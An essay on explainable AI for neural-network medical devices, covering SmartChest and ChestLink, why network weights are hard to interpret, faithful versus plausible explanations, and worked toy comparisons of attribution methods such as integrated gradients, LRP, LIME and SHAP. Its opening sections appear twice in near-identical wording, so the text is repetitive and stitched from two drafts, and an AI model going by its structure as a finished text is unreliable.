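# Explainable AI for neural networks in medical decision support

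## Neural networks in medical devices, and what it means to follow their decisions

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them. In medicine it deals mostly with decision support, which is software that advises a clinician, who remains responsible for the decision. People have wanted explanations from such software since it was first built. *What do we need to build explainable AI systems for the medical domain?* (Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues, 2017) recounts that early programs reasoned with symbols that people could read, so they could print a trace of the steps behind a conclusion. Many newer devices instead contain an artificial neural network, a function with many numerical weights that a computer has adjusted to fit past cases. A network contains no written rules from which to print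 such a trace. A large literature has not settled whether another kind of explanation can replace the trace, and whether it can do so reliably enough for a clinician to follow what the machine has done.

### From X-ray to worklist

Milvue's SmartChest is a typical device of this kind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in May 2024. It checks frontal chest X-rays of adults for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and pleural effusion (fluid in the same space).

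The software automatically receives the X-ray from the hospital's image archive, resizes and normalises it, and passes it to a neural network. Milvue trained the network on 9,560 X-rays from four French institutions, of which 1,435 showed an effusion, 713 showed a pneumothorax and 7,412 showed neither. A network of this type produces a score for each condition, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. If the answer is yes, the radiologist's worklist shows "SUSPECTED FINDING" and the name of the condition with the case. If the answer is no, it shows "CASE PROCESSED". All this takes a little over two seconds on a local server.

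Whoever chooses the threshold faces a trade-off, because a lower threshold catches more of the sick (higher sensitivity) but raises more false alarms among the healthy (lower specificity). In a test on 300 American cases, SmartChest detected pneumothorax with a sensitivity of 92.7 per cent and a specificity of 97.3 per cent. The FDA record of another chest X-ray device, republished by Innolitics, gives a sensitivity of 93.9 per cent and a specificity of 92.2 per cent at what the maker calls a "balanced" operating point, though the maker could have chosen a different balance. The radiologist at the worklist does not see SmartChest's score or threshold, as neither is in the FDA's list of its outputs.

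SmartChest may not direct attention to a particular part of the image, and nobody may base a clinical decision on its result alone. It does not remove cases from the queue, and a specialist reads every X-ray, whether or not the software flags it. The same limits apply to qXR-PTX-PE, a competing product that the FDA cleared in August 2023. That product does not mark the original image.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports on some chest X-rays without a doctor. According to Oxipit's *UKIO 2024 highlights*, it separates X-rays that are healthy with high confidence from those in which it cannot rule out disease. It issues the finished report for the healthy group, and later treatment decisions rest on that report, as Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* explains. ChestLink has had a European CE mark since 2022, according to FDAnews' *Oxipit Obtains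 CE Mark for Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application* (2022). When it clears an X-ray, no user is there to decide whether to follow its output, and safety depends on the error rate and later audits. Explanation matters most for devices like SmartChest, where a person considers the output before it affects the patient.

### What the network computes

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer consists of simple units called neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, its output is

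h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The first layer takes the brightness values of pixels as inputs, and the last layer outputs the score. Training repeatedly runs known cases through the network, measures how far the score is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Convolutional networks, the type used in SmartChest, apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so they can detect a pattern wherever it occurs.

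A small example shows why the weights in a neural network are hard to interpret. Take a neuron with three pixels as inputs, weights of 1.5, −2 and 0.5, and a constant of 0.1. If the pixels have brightness 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the sum is −1.2 and the output is zero. Dimming the middle pixel to 0.8 changes nothing, because the sum is still negative. Dimming it to 0.1 brings the sum to 0.4, and the neuron passes a signal on. So the weight of −2 has no effect in one image and a decisive effect in another. The non-linear function makes a weight's effect depend on the case. Without it, the whole network would reduce mathematically to a single weighted sum, and a clinician could read it like an ordinary risk score in which each extra decade of age adds two points for everybody.

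A neural network's decisions are also hard to follow because it has so many weights, sometimes millions (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020, *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*), and most of them have no clinical name. A weight in a middle layer multiplies the output of another neuron, which need not correspond to anything a doctor measures, so even a complete and accurate printout of the weights would be of no use on a ward.

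Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that a neural network is already explainable. On their account, its weights, its input and the rules of arithmetic together explain its output, just as laws and initial conditions explain a physical event. Adding more layers makes this explanation hard to understand, but it is still an explanation. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that people find easier to understand. I think they are right about where the difficulty lies, but the risk then lies in the conversion, since the easier explanation may no longer describe the same computation.

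## Neural networks in medical devices, and what it means to follow their decisions

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that aims to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to their users. In medicine, it deals mostly with decision support software, which advises a clinician who remains responsible for the decision. People have wanted explanations from such software for as long as it has existed. Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017) recount in *What do we need to build explainable AI systems for the medical domain?* that early programs reasoned with symbols people could read, so they could print the steps behind a conclusion. Many newer devices instead contain an artificial neural network, a function with many numerical weights that a computer has adjusted to fit past cases. A network has no written rules from which to print such steps. Researchers still disagree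 about whether another kind of explanation can replace them reliably enough for a clinician to follow what the machine has done.

### From X-ray to worklist

SmartChest, made by Milvue, is a typical decision-support device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, cleared it in May 2024. It checks frontal chest X-rays of adults for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and pleural effusion (fluid in the same space).

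The software automatically receives the X-ray from the hospital's image archive, resizes and normalises it, and passes it to a neural network. Milvue trained the network on 9,560 X-rays from four French institutions, of which 7,412 showed no finding, 1,435 an effusion and 713 a pneumothorax. A network of this type produces a score for each condition, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. If the answer is yes, the radiologist's worklist shows "SUSPECTED FINDING" and the name of the condition with the case; if it is no, the worklist shows "CASE PROCESSED". The whole process takes a little over two seconds on a local server.

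Someone has to choose the threshold. A lower one catches more sick patients (higher sensitivity) but raises more false alarms among healthy ones (lower specificity). In a test on 300 American cases, SmartChest detected pneumothorax with a sensitivity of 92.7 per cent and a specificity of 97.3 per cent. The Innolitics website lists 93.9 and 92.2 per cent for another chest X-ray device at a "balanced" operating point, which implies that other operating points were possible. The radiologist at the worklist sees none of this information, and the FDA's list of SmartChest's outputs includes neither the score nor the threshold.

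SmartChest's permitted use is narrow. It is not meant to direct attention to a particular part of the image or to serve as the sole basis for a clinical decision. It does not remove cases from the queue, and a specialist reads every X-ray, flagged or not. Similar limits apply to qXR-PTX-PE, a competing product that the FDA cleared in August 2023. It does not mark the original image.

Oxipit's *UKIO 2024 highlights* describes how the Lithuanian company's ChestLink separates chest X-rays that are healthy with high confidence from those in which it cannot rule out disease. ChestLink then issues the finished report for the healthy group. No doctor takes part, and future treatment decisions rest on the result, according to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*. ChestLink received European approval in April 2022, according to FDAnews' *Oxipit Obtains CE Mark for Autonomous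 AI Medical Imaging Application* (2022). When ChestLink clears an X-ray, no user is there to follow or reject its decision, so safety depends on the error rate. Explanation to a user matters for devices like SmartChest, where a person considers the output before it affects the patient.

### What the network computes

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer consists of simple units called neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, its output is

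h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The first layer takes the brightness values of pixels as inputs, and the last layer outputs the score. To train the network, developers repeatedly run known cases through it, measure how far the score is from the right answer, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Convolutional networks, the type in SmartChest, apply the same small sets of weights at every position in the image, so they can detect a pattern wherever it occurs.

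A toy example with one neuron shows why neural networks are hard to read. The neuron takes three pixels as inputs, with weights of 1.5, −2 and 0.5, and adds a constant of 0.1. If the pixels have brightness 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the sum is −1.2, which the non-linear function turns into an output of zero. Dimming the middle pixel from 0.9 to 0.8 changes nothing, because the sum is still negative. Dimming it to 0.1 raises the sum to 0.4, and the neuron passes on a signal. The weight of −2 stays the same, but its effect on the output depends on the image. Without the non-linear function, all the network's layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and a clinician could read it like an ordinary risk score in which each extra decade of age adds two points for everybody.

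Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) note in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* that some neural networks have millions of weights. Most of these weights have no clinical name. A weight in a middle layer multiplies the output of another neuron, which need not correspond to anything a doctor measures. Even a complete and accurate printout of the weights would therefore be of no use to doctors on a ward.

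Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that a neural network is already explainable in the sense used by philosophers of science, however complex it is. Complexity instead makes the explanation harder to understand. Interpretation, on their account, means turning one explanation into another that people find easier to understand. However, the easier explanation may no longer describe the same computation.

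### Faithful or plausible, local or global

Amann and colleagues describe a model, built by researchers at Mount Sinai hospital, that distinguished high-risk patients from others very well using X-rays. Its performance collapsed elsewhere because it had been responding to traces of the particular X-ray machine that the hospital used for its high-risk intensive-care patients.

Suppose a radiologist had asked for a heatmap, an image in which colour marks the regions that contributed most to the score. Because the network relied on traces left by the machine, a map highlighting the lungs would have been plausible, meaning that it looked right to a doctor, but false. A map highlighting the traces would have been faithful, meaning that it matched what the network computed, and it would have been useful because it looked absurd. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Tjoa and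 Guan, 2021) gives a similar example, in which a highlighted patch containing a cat seems an obvious reason for the label "cat", although the algorithm may have used objects in the background. Explanations are hard to check because nobody has the true explanation to compare them with (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021, *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*).

Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, divide faithfulness, which they call fidelity, into two requirements. The explanation must be true to the model, and it must be complete, meaning it contains enough information to compute the output from the input. A heatmap is incomplete because no one can work out the score from its colours. They add that an explanation must also be clear and compact for a person to understand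 it. A full list of the network's weights meets both requirements of fidelity but is far from compact.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, and a global explanation concerns the network's behaviour in general. For a network that predicts which ward patients will deteriorate, a ranking that puts blood pressure first across all patients is a global explanation. A statement that one patient's score rose mainly because of her breathing rate is a local explanation, and the two need not agree. Amann and colleagues draw a comparison with laboratory tests, which doctors have long used knowing which reactions produce results in general but without being able to explain any individual result. They think global explanations may suffice for some uses of AI, depending on the risk, while other uses will also need local explanations.

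### Four abilities, and what a guarantee would require

The literature has no settled definition of what it means for a user to follow a machine's decision. Holzinger and colleagues ask that medical experts be able to understand and retrace the machine's decision process on demand, but they give no test for whether this has been achieved. The working definition used here consists of four abilities the user should have. Parts of it have precedents, but the definition as a whole does not come from any survey, standard or law.

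The user must first read the output correctly. "CASE PROCESSED" on a SmartChest worklist looks like an all-clear, but the FDA summary warns against treating an unflagged case as one in which disease is excluded. A tired reader could make this mistake for reasons unrelated to how neural networks work.

The next step is to name the evidence that the network used. At Mount Sinai, that would have meant identifying the machine as the source of the score. An explanation can help a user do this only if it is faithful and the user interprets it properly.

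Following a decision also includes predicting how the output would change if the case were different, such as whether the flag would disappear if the effusion were half the size or if the patient had lain down for the X-ray. *A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine* (Combi, Amico and colleagues, 2022) similarly counts a person's ability to consistently predict a model's results as part of interpretability.

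The remaining ability, and the most important for the patient, is recognising when the output is wrong. A radiologist cannot do this from accuracy figures alone, because they show how often the device errs but not which outputs are wrong. About 7.5 per cent of SmartChest's training images, which came from unfiltered streams of exams, showed a pneumothorax. At that rate, 75 of 1,000 patients would have the condition. With its tested sensitivity and specificity, the device would flag about 70 of them, miss about 5 and raise about 25 false alarms, so roughly one pneumothorax flag in four would be wrong.

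A user can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a heatmap may correctly show the user that the network relied on the edge of the lung, but the user may not notice that the network misclassified a skin fold there as a pneumothorax. A good radiologist may catch that error just by reading the X-ray, without knowing what the network relied on. A study that measures one ability therefore provides little evidence about the others.

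A guarantee must hold for every intended user and every case in scope, within a stated error rate, so evidence that explanations help on average is not enough. For SmartChest, the scope would be frontal X-rays of adults, and the users would be specialists qualified to read them. For each ability, somebody would have to define a right answer, set a tolerable rate of wrong answers, and show that users stay below it. The published sensitivity and specificity do not show this, because they describe the network's performance rather than that of its users.

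Establishing a low error rate takes many cases. If one user made no mistakes in 300 independent cases, the result would support, at 95 per cent confidence, only the claim that this user's error rate is below about 1 per cent on cases like those in the test. Performance is even harder to establish for small subgroups. In the pneumothorax study for qXR-PTX-PE, which covered 613 scans, the FDA reports an overall AUC of 98.9 (a measure of how well the scores separate sick from healthy, with 100 as perfect). For the 37 scans without a recorded gender, the AUC was 92.5, with a confidence interval from 85 to 100. The difference may be noise, but a guarantee would require ruling out a real drop in performance.

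Engineering in general is far from providing assurances of this sort. Tambon and colleagues reviewed 217 papers on machine learning in safety-critical systems, mainly in transport. They define certification as a third party's written assurance that a product meets specified requirements, and in 2021 they found no method that provided it for machine-learning software. They considered only the machine, whereas a guarantee that people can follow its decisions must also account for the user.

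### Two families of explanation, and other ways to divide them

Surveys commonly group explanation methods by whether they are applied after training or built into the model. Post-hoc methods explain a trained network that was not designed to be readable. The alternative, which Holzinger and colleagues call ante-hoc, is to build a model whose structure forces its output through steps that a person is meant to be able to read. Their examples include decision trees, linear regression, and additive models that had performed well on large sets of patient data.

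Later surveys draw the same distinction under different names. Amann and colleagues contrast inherent explainability with explainability that other methods approximate. Markus and colleagues distinguish explainable modelling from post-hoc explanation. Tambon and colleagues distinguish inherently interpretable models from post-hoc techniques, which were far more popular in the papers they reviewed. Most of the inherently interpretable models in these surveys are not neural networks. The interpretable-by-design networks relevant here are attempts to build that property into neural networks, which otherwise lack it.

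The distinction between post-hoc explanations and intrinsically interpretable models matters because a post-hoc explanation is separate from the network and can disagree with it. An intrinsically interpretable model is its own explanation, and Markus and colleagues hold that this guarantees fidelity by design. Even if so, fidelity means only that the explanation matches the computation. In the same survey, they warn that explanations cannot guarantee a model's other desirable properties, such as robustness. Fidelity also doesn't ensure that a clinician reads the steps correctly.

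Still, the division is a convention. Tjoa and Guan, whose survey is also directed at medicine, classify explanations by what they demand of the person reading them. Their first category, perceptive interpretability, covers explanations people can take in directly, which are heatmaps and other importance scores, pictures of what activates particular neurons, and verbal statements. Their second, interpretability by mathematical structures, covers outputs that readers can understand only after a further step of reasoning. A heatmap computed after training and a sentence that a model was built to produce both count as perceptive, although the usual division would separate them. This scheme may be more practical for a device maker designing a screen. It is less helpful for judging faithfulness because, as Tjoa and Guan caution, the fact that an explanation is easy to take in is no evidence that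 it is true.

Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, divides explanation methods into three groups: post-hoc, in-hoc and intrinsic. In-hoc methods draw on the network's internals while it produces an output, or alter its training to obtain extra information. Swamy's example is Grad-CAM, which makes heatmaps from signals inside the network. Tambon and colleagues class heatmaps for convolutional networks as post-hoc because the explanation is produced after the network is complete. Swamy separates in-hoc methods because they are tied directly to the model's internals and therefore, Swamy argues, accurate. This is a claim about faithfulness, which has to be established by testing.

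Combi and colleagues concede that the distinction between ante-hoc and post-hoc is "sometimes subtle", and it can even apply between parts of a single network. Some designs first predict signs that clinicians name, such as an irregular border, and then derive the diagnosis from those signs. A dermatologist can follow the second step, but the first uses ordinary neural network layers, and nobody can tell from their weights how they detect an irregular border.

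## Explaining a trained network by scoring its inputs

Attribution is the most common kind of post-hoc explanation. It scores how much each input contributed to a particular output. When the inputs are pixels, the software usually displays the scores as a heatmap. When the inputs are measurements such as blood pressure, it can list them in order of the size of their scores.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of imaging AI, 37 of which used attribution. The review sorts attribution methods by how they compute the scores. Gradient methods measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Propagation methods pass the output back through the network layer by layer. Perturbation methods remove parts of the input and record how the output changes.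 The 51 studies used explanation methods 101 times in total, including gradient methods 45 times, perturbation methods 23 times and propagation methods 13 times. Devices on sale may use a different mix of methods from these research studies.

A toy risk score with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let a be 1 if the patient's blood lactate is raised (often a sign that tissues are short of oxygen) and 0 if it is not. Let b be 1 if the blood pressure is low and 0 if it is not. The score is

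f(a, b) = max(0, a + 2b − 1)

This is a single neuron with weights of 1 for raised lactate and 2 for low blood pressure, and a constant of −1. A patient with neither sign scores 0, as does a patient with raised lactate alone. Low blood pressure alone gives 1, and both signs together give 2. The patient here has both signs, and the comparison case, or baseline, has neither. Each method must estimate how much lactate and blood pressure contributed to the score of 2. This is difficult because raised lactate adds nothing by itself but adds 1 when blood pressure is low.

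### Gradient methods

The gradient for an input is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Software can compute the gradients for every pixel of an X-ray in one backward pass through the network, which makes this the cheapest kind of attribution. For the patient with both signs, the neuron is active, so the gradients are simply its weights, 1 for lactate and 2 for blood pressure. A common version multiplies each gradient by the value of the input:

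φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Both inputs equal 1, so the attributions are again 1 and 2. They add up to 3, but the score is 2. The score stays at zero until a + 2b exceeds 1, and the gradient at the patient's own values does not reflect that flat stretch.

Gradients can be even more misleading where the score is flat. Suppose the maker caps the risk score at 1. The patient now scores 1, and a slight change in lactate or blood pressure doesn't alter the score, so both gradients are zero and neither measurement appears to matter. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a smoother example, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, f(x) rises by 0.993, yet the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034.

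Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The software starts at the baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the patient's input x, and averages the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the path completed. In the example, both inputs equal α, so the score is max(0, 3α − 1). The score and both gradients are zero for the first third of the path. For the remaining two thirds, the gradient is 1 for lactate and 2 for blood pressure. Lactate therefore receives ⅔ × 1 = 0.67 and blood pressure ⅔ × 2 = 1.33, which add up to 2.

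The changes along the path must add up to the difference between the patient's score and the baseline's, a property known as completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that completeness gives an attribution's size and sign their meaning. Without it, an attribution of 1.33 would have no obvious unit.

The drawback of integrated gradients is that the path includes inputs no patient could have. At its midpoint lactate is "half raised", although the score allows only yes or no. In the version capped at 1, low blood pressure alone already brings the score to 1, and lactate makes no difference to any possible patient. Integrated gradients still give lactate 0.33 and blood pressure 0.67, because lactate affects the score at the intermediate points.

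Grad-CAM was the most frequent method in the clinician studies, with 20 of the 101 uses. It applies to convolutional networks, so the risk score cannot serve as an example. A convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, and each map records how strongly one learned pattern matched at each position in the image. The software picks a layer, usually the last convolutional one, and computes the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of every map. It averages these gradients over each map to get one weight per map, adds the weighted maps together, and sets negative totals to zero:

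αₖ = average over all cells of ∂f/∂Aᵏ

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Aᵏ is the k-th feature map and L is the heatmap. Suppose there are two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.25. A cell where their values are 4 and 2 scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and is highlighted. A cell where their values are 1 and 4 scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is set to zero.

The software then stretches the grid to the size of the scan. *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes the result as a "coarse localization map". If the grid has 7 × 7 cells and the network takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. The stretching produces the smooth blobs on the heatmap, which cannot trace something as thin as the edge of a collapsed lung.

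Grad-CAM also sets negative totals to zero, so its map does not show which regions counted against the finding. The averaging step can hide an influence altogether. If a feature map has a gradient of +1 in one cell and −1 in another, its weight is zero, although both cells affected the score. A later variant, HiResCAM, avoids this by keeping each cell's gradient separate, as Sarpong and Commey explain.

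### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output score as a quantity to share out. It divides the score among the neurons that fed the output, in proportion to what each of them sent, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons in the layer before, and continues until it reaches the pixels or measurements. In its basic form the rule is

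Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

Rⱼ is the share, or relevance, assigned to neuron j, and zᵢⱼ is input i's contribution to that neuron. The risk score has only one neuron to go back through. Lactate contributed 1 and blood pressure 2, so lactate gets a third of the score (0.67) and blood pressure two thirds (1.33). Integrated gradients gives the same result. The two methods always agree for a single neuron of this type if its output is zero at an all-zero baseline.

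The developer also has to decide how to treat the constant of −1 that the neuron adds. The rule above leaves it out. A version that counts it among the contributions divides by 2 instead of 3 and gives lactate 1, blood pressure 2 and the constant −1. The division becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so one version adds a small number to the denominator and another gives extra weight to positive contributions. Developers often combine several rules in one network, and Sarpong and Commey report that such combinations have matched the behaviour of models better than any single rule.

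In networks with more layers, LRP can depend on how engineers happened to build the network. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks:

f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The networks f and g give the same output for every input and differ only in whether they subtract the 1 early or late. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both outputs are 1. The basic LRP rule gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g, while integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Two devices using LRP could therefore give the same result for every patient and still display different heatmaps. An engineer inspecting the internal steps may want to see that difference. It doesn't help a clinician who wants to know how the scan affected the result, and I think Sundararajan and colleagues are right to count it as a defect for that purpose.

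### Removing inputs and running the network again

Occlusion is the simplest perturbation method. The software replaces part of the input with a neutral value, runs the network again and records the fall in the score:

φₚ = f(x) − f(x with part p replaced)

On an X-ray, occlusion slides a grey square across the image and measures how much the output changes at each position. Setting lactate to normal lowers the risk score from 2 to 1, so lactate gets 1. Setting blood pressure to normal lowers it from 2 to 0, so blood pressure gets 2. The total is again 3, this time because occlusion counts one of the patient's two points twice. That point requires both signs to be present, so removing either one loses it.

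LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes many combinations of parts. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe how it handles an image. The software divides the image into patches called superpixels and creates altered copies in which some patches are missing, each filled with an average of its neighbours. It runs the network on every copy and then fits a plain weighted sum to the results:

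g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Each zᵢ is 1 if patch i is present and 0 if it is missing. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the explanation simple. The fitted weights φ₁ to φₙ are the attributions.

With this risk score, only four copies are possible, and their scores are 0, 0, 1 and 2. If all four count equally and there is no penalty, the best fit is −0.25 + 0.5a + 1.5b. For this patient the fitted sum gives 1.75 instead of 2, so the explanation is slightly wrong for the case it explains. If the weight of a copy halves with every sign removed, the fit becomes −0.44 + 0.67a + 1.67b, which gives 1.89. As the weights of the altered copies shrink towards zero, the attributions approach 1 and 2, the values that occlusion gives. The attribution for lactate can therefore double depending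 on how the developer defines a similar case.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint project. Imagine that the inputs switch from the baseline to the patient's values one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the score when it switches, and its Shapley value is the average credit over every possible order. For d inputs, which together form the set N, the formula is

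φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

S is a set of inputs already switched to the patient's values, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f(S) is the score when only those inputs have been switched. The factorial fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before input i.

Two inputs can switch in only two orders. If lactate switches first, the score stays at 0 and blood pressure then raises it to 2, so lactate gets a credit of 0 and blood pressure gets 2. If blood pressure switches first, it raises the score to 1 and lactate then raises it to 2, so each gets a credit of 1. The average credits are 0.5 for lactate and 1.5 for blood pressure. They add up to 2 because the credits in each order add up to the full rise from the baseline.

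Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP and proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have three properties they consider desirable. Computing the values exactly requires the score for every subset of inputs, which means more than a million runs for 20 inputs, and an X-ray has far more pixels than that. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general solution.

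In practice, software estimates the values. Kernel SHAP fits the same weighted sum as LIME, with a particular set of weights, and forces the fit to be exact for the complete input and the baseline. In the lactate example, it returns exactly 0.5 and 1.5. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also lists shortcuts for particular types of model and methods that sample combinations of inputs.

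Perturbation methods work with any model because they need only its inputs and outputs. *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Diagnosis* (Patrício, Neves and Teixeira, 2022) calls such methods model-agnostic. A hospital could in principle apply them to a device without the maker's help, whereas gradients and LRP require access to the network itself. The hospital would still need the device's score to detect small effects. With a product like SmartChest, which puts only a yes or a no on the worklist, occlusion could show only which patches of the X-ray make the flag disappear when covered.

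### Why correct methods disagree

The table gives each method's results for the same patient, score and baseline. The LRP version leaves out the constant, and the LIME version weights all copies equally.

| Method | Raised lactate | Low blood pressure | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| LRP | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
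| LIME | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2, less a constant of 0.25 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

None of these rows contains a mistake. If the score were a + 2b, every method would give 1 and 2. The methods disagree because the patient gets one point only when both signs are present. Shapley values split that point equally between the signs, occlusion counts it twice, and integrated gradients divide the entire score in the ratio of the two weights. The network computes only the total, so nothing in it determines which division is right.

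Checking that the attributions add up to the network's score confirms their total, but not whether the score is divided correctly among the inputs. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both pass this check with different numbers, and an absurd attribution of 2 to lactate and 0 to blood pressure would also pass.

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their own argument for integrated gradients. Their example is the function min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁, the input that limits it, while Shapley values give half to each input. "It seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other", they write.

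Sarpong and Commey conclude more broadly that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that when two methods with different assumptions disagree, the disagreement reflects those assumptions and not the model. This is true of the risk score, where anyone can check the arithmetic. But a radiologist with two conflicting heatmaps cannot tell whether the methods define contribution differently or one of the programs has a fault.

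### Choices the user does not see

Every method in the table ranks blood pressure above lactate, so a ranked list would look the same whichever method the maker chose. A different baseline can change the ranking. Suppose the device compares the patient with a typical patient on a ward where everyone has low blood pressure. This baseline has a score of 1, which leaves a difference of 1 to explain. Integrated gradients and Shapley values now both give lactate 1 and blood pressure 0, so lactate moves to the top of the list, although neither the patient nor the network has changed. Both lists are correct, but the first compares the patient with a person who has neither sign and the second with the typical patient on the ward, so a user needs to know the baseline to interpret either list.

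According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), the usual reference is the model's average output or its output for a baseline input suited to the field. For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image, which they regard as an absence of signal. But black on a chest X-ray usually represents air, including the air outside the lung in a pneumothorax. Their formula multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so a completely black pixel gets an attribution of zero however much the network relied on it. The heatmap could leave the pneumothorax blank and colour only the brighter tissue around it.

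SHAP involves a similar decision about how to fill in missing inputs. Abnormal lactate and abnormal blood pressure tend to occur together. In an extreme case, half of the reference patients have both signs and half have neither, so the average score is 1. To calculate a score with blood pressure missing, the software can draw blood pressure values from all reference patients or only from those whose lactate matches the patient's. Drawing from all of them creates combinations that never occur in the data and assigns 0.25 to lactate and 0.75 to blood pressure. Drawing from matching patients assigns 0.5 to each, because either sign can be inferred from the other. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using matching patients but offer drawing from all patients as a simplifying approximation. Sarpong and Commey describe a continuing dispute over which is better and ask anyone who publishes Shapley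 values to state which version they used.

The precision of estimated Shapley values depends on how many random orders the software samples. With a single order, the software would report either 0 and 2 or 1 and 1 in the example, never the true averages. With ten orders, the estimate for lactate would typically be off by about 0.16, and with a thousand by about 0.016. Running the explanation twice on the same patient can therefore give different answers. Integrated gradients involve no random sampling, but the software must approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. With 20 steps, the example gives 0.7 and 1.4, a total of 2.1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 per cent of the right value, although a translation network needed up to 1,000. They advise developers to compare the total with the actual difference in scores and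 add steps if the two do not match, but a clinician cannot make that comparison from the finished heatmap.

Grad-CAM users must also choose a layer. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their feature maps tend to respond to simple patterns such as edges, which may have little to do with the diagnosis. The last layer is closer to the decision but has a much coarser grid. Choosing the patch size in occlusion and LIME involves a similar compromise.

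Readers also need to know a heatmap's colour scale. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, and displayed positive attributions in green and negative ones in red. In the same paper, a figure about text uses red for positive attributions. A display that ignored the sign would colour evidence for and against a disease alike. If the software makes the largest value on every heatmap bright red, the brightest spot on a scan with a score of 0.02 will be as vivid as the brightest spot on a scan with a score of 0.98.

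### What the clinician can read from the result

For the patient with both signs, a device that used Shapley values might list low blood pressure at +1.5 and raised lactate at +0.5. Bringing lactate back to normal would lower the score by 1, though a doctor could easily expect a drop of only 0.5 from the list. In a patient with normal blood pressure, raised lactate would add nothing. Occlusion gives the exact effect of correcting one sign, because it measures that effect directly, but adding its two numbers would suggest that correcting both signs lowers the score by 3, when the score is only 2. No pair of numbers can describe all four cases, because the effect of each sign depends on the other. The list identifies the inputs that counted, but to predict how the output would change if the signs were different, the doctor needs the formula or another run of the network.

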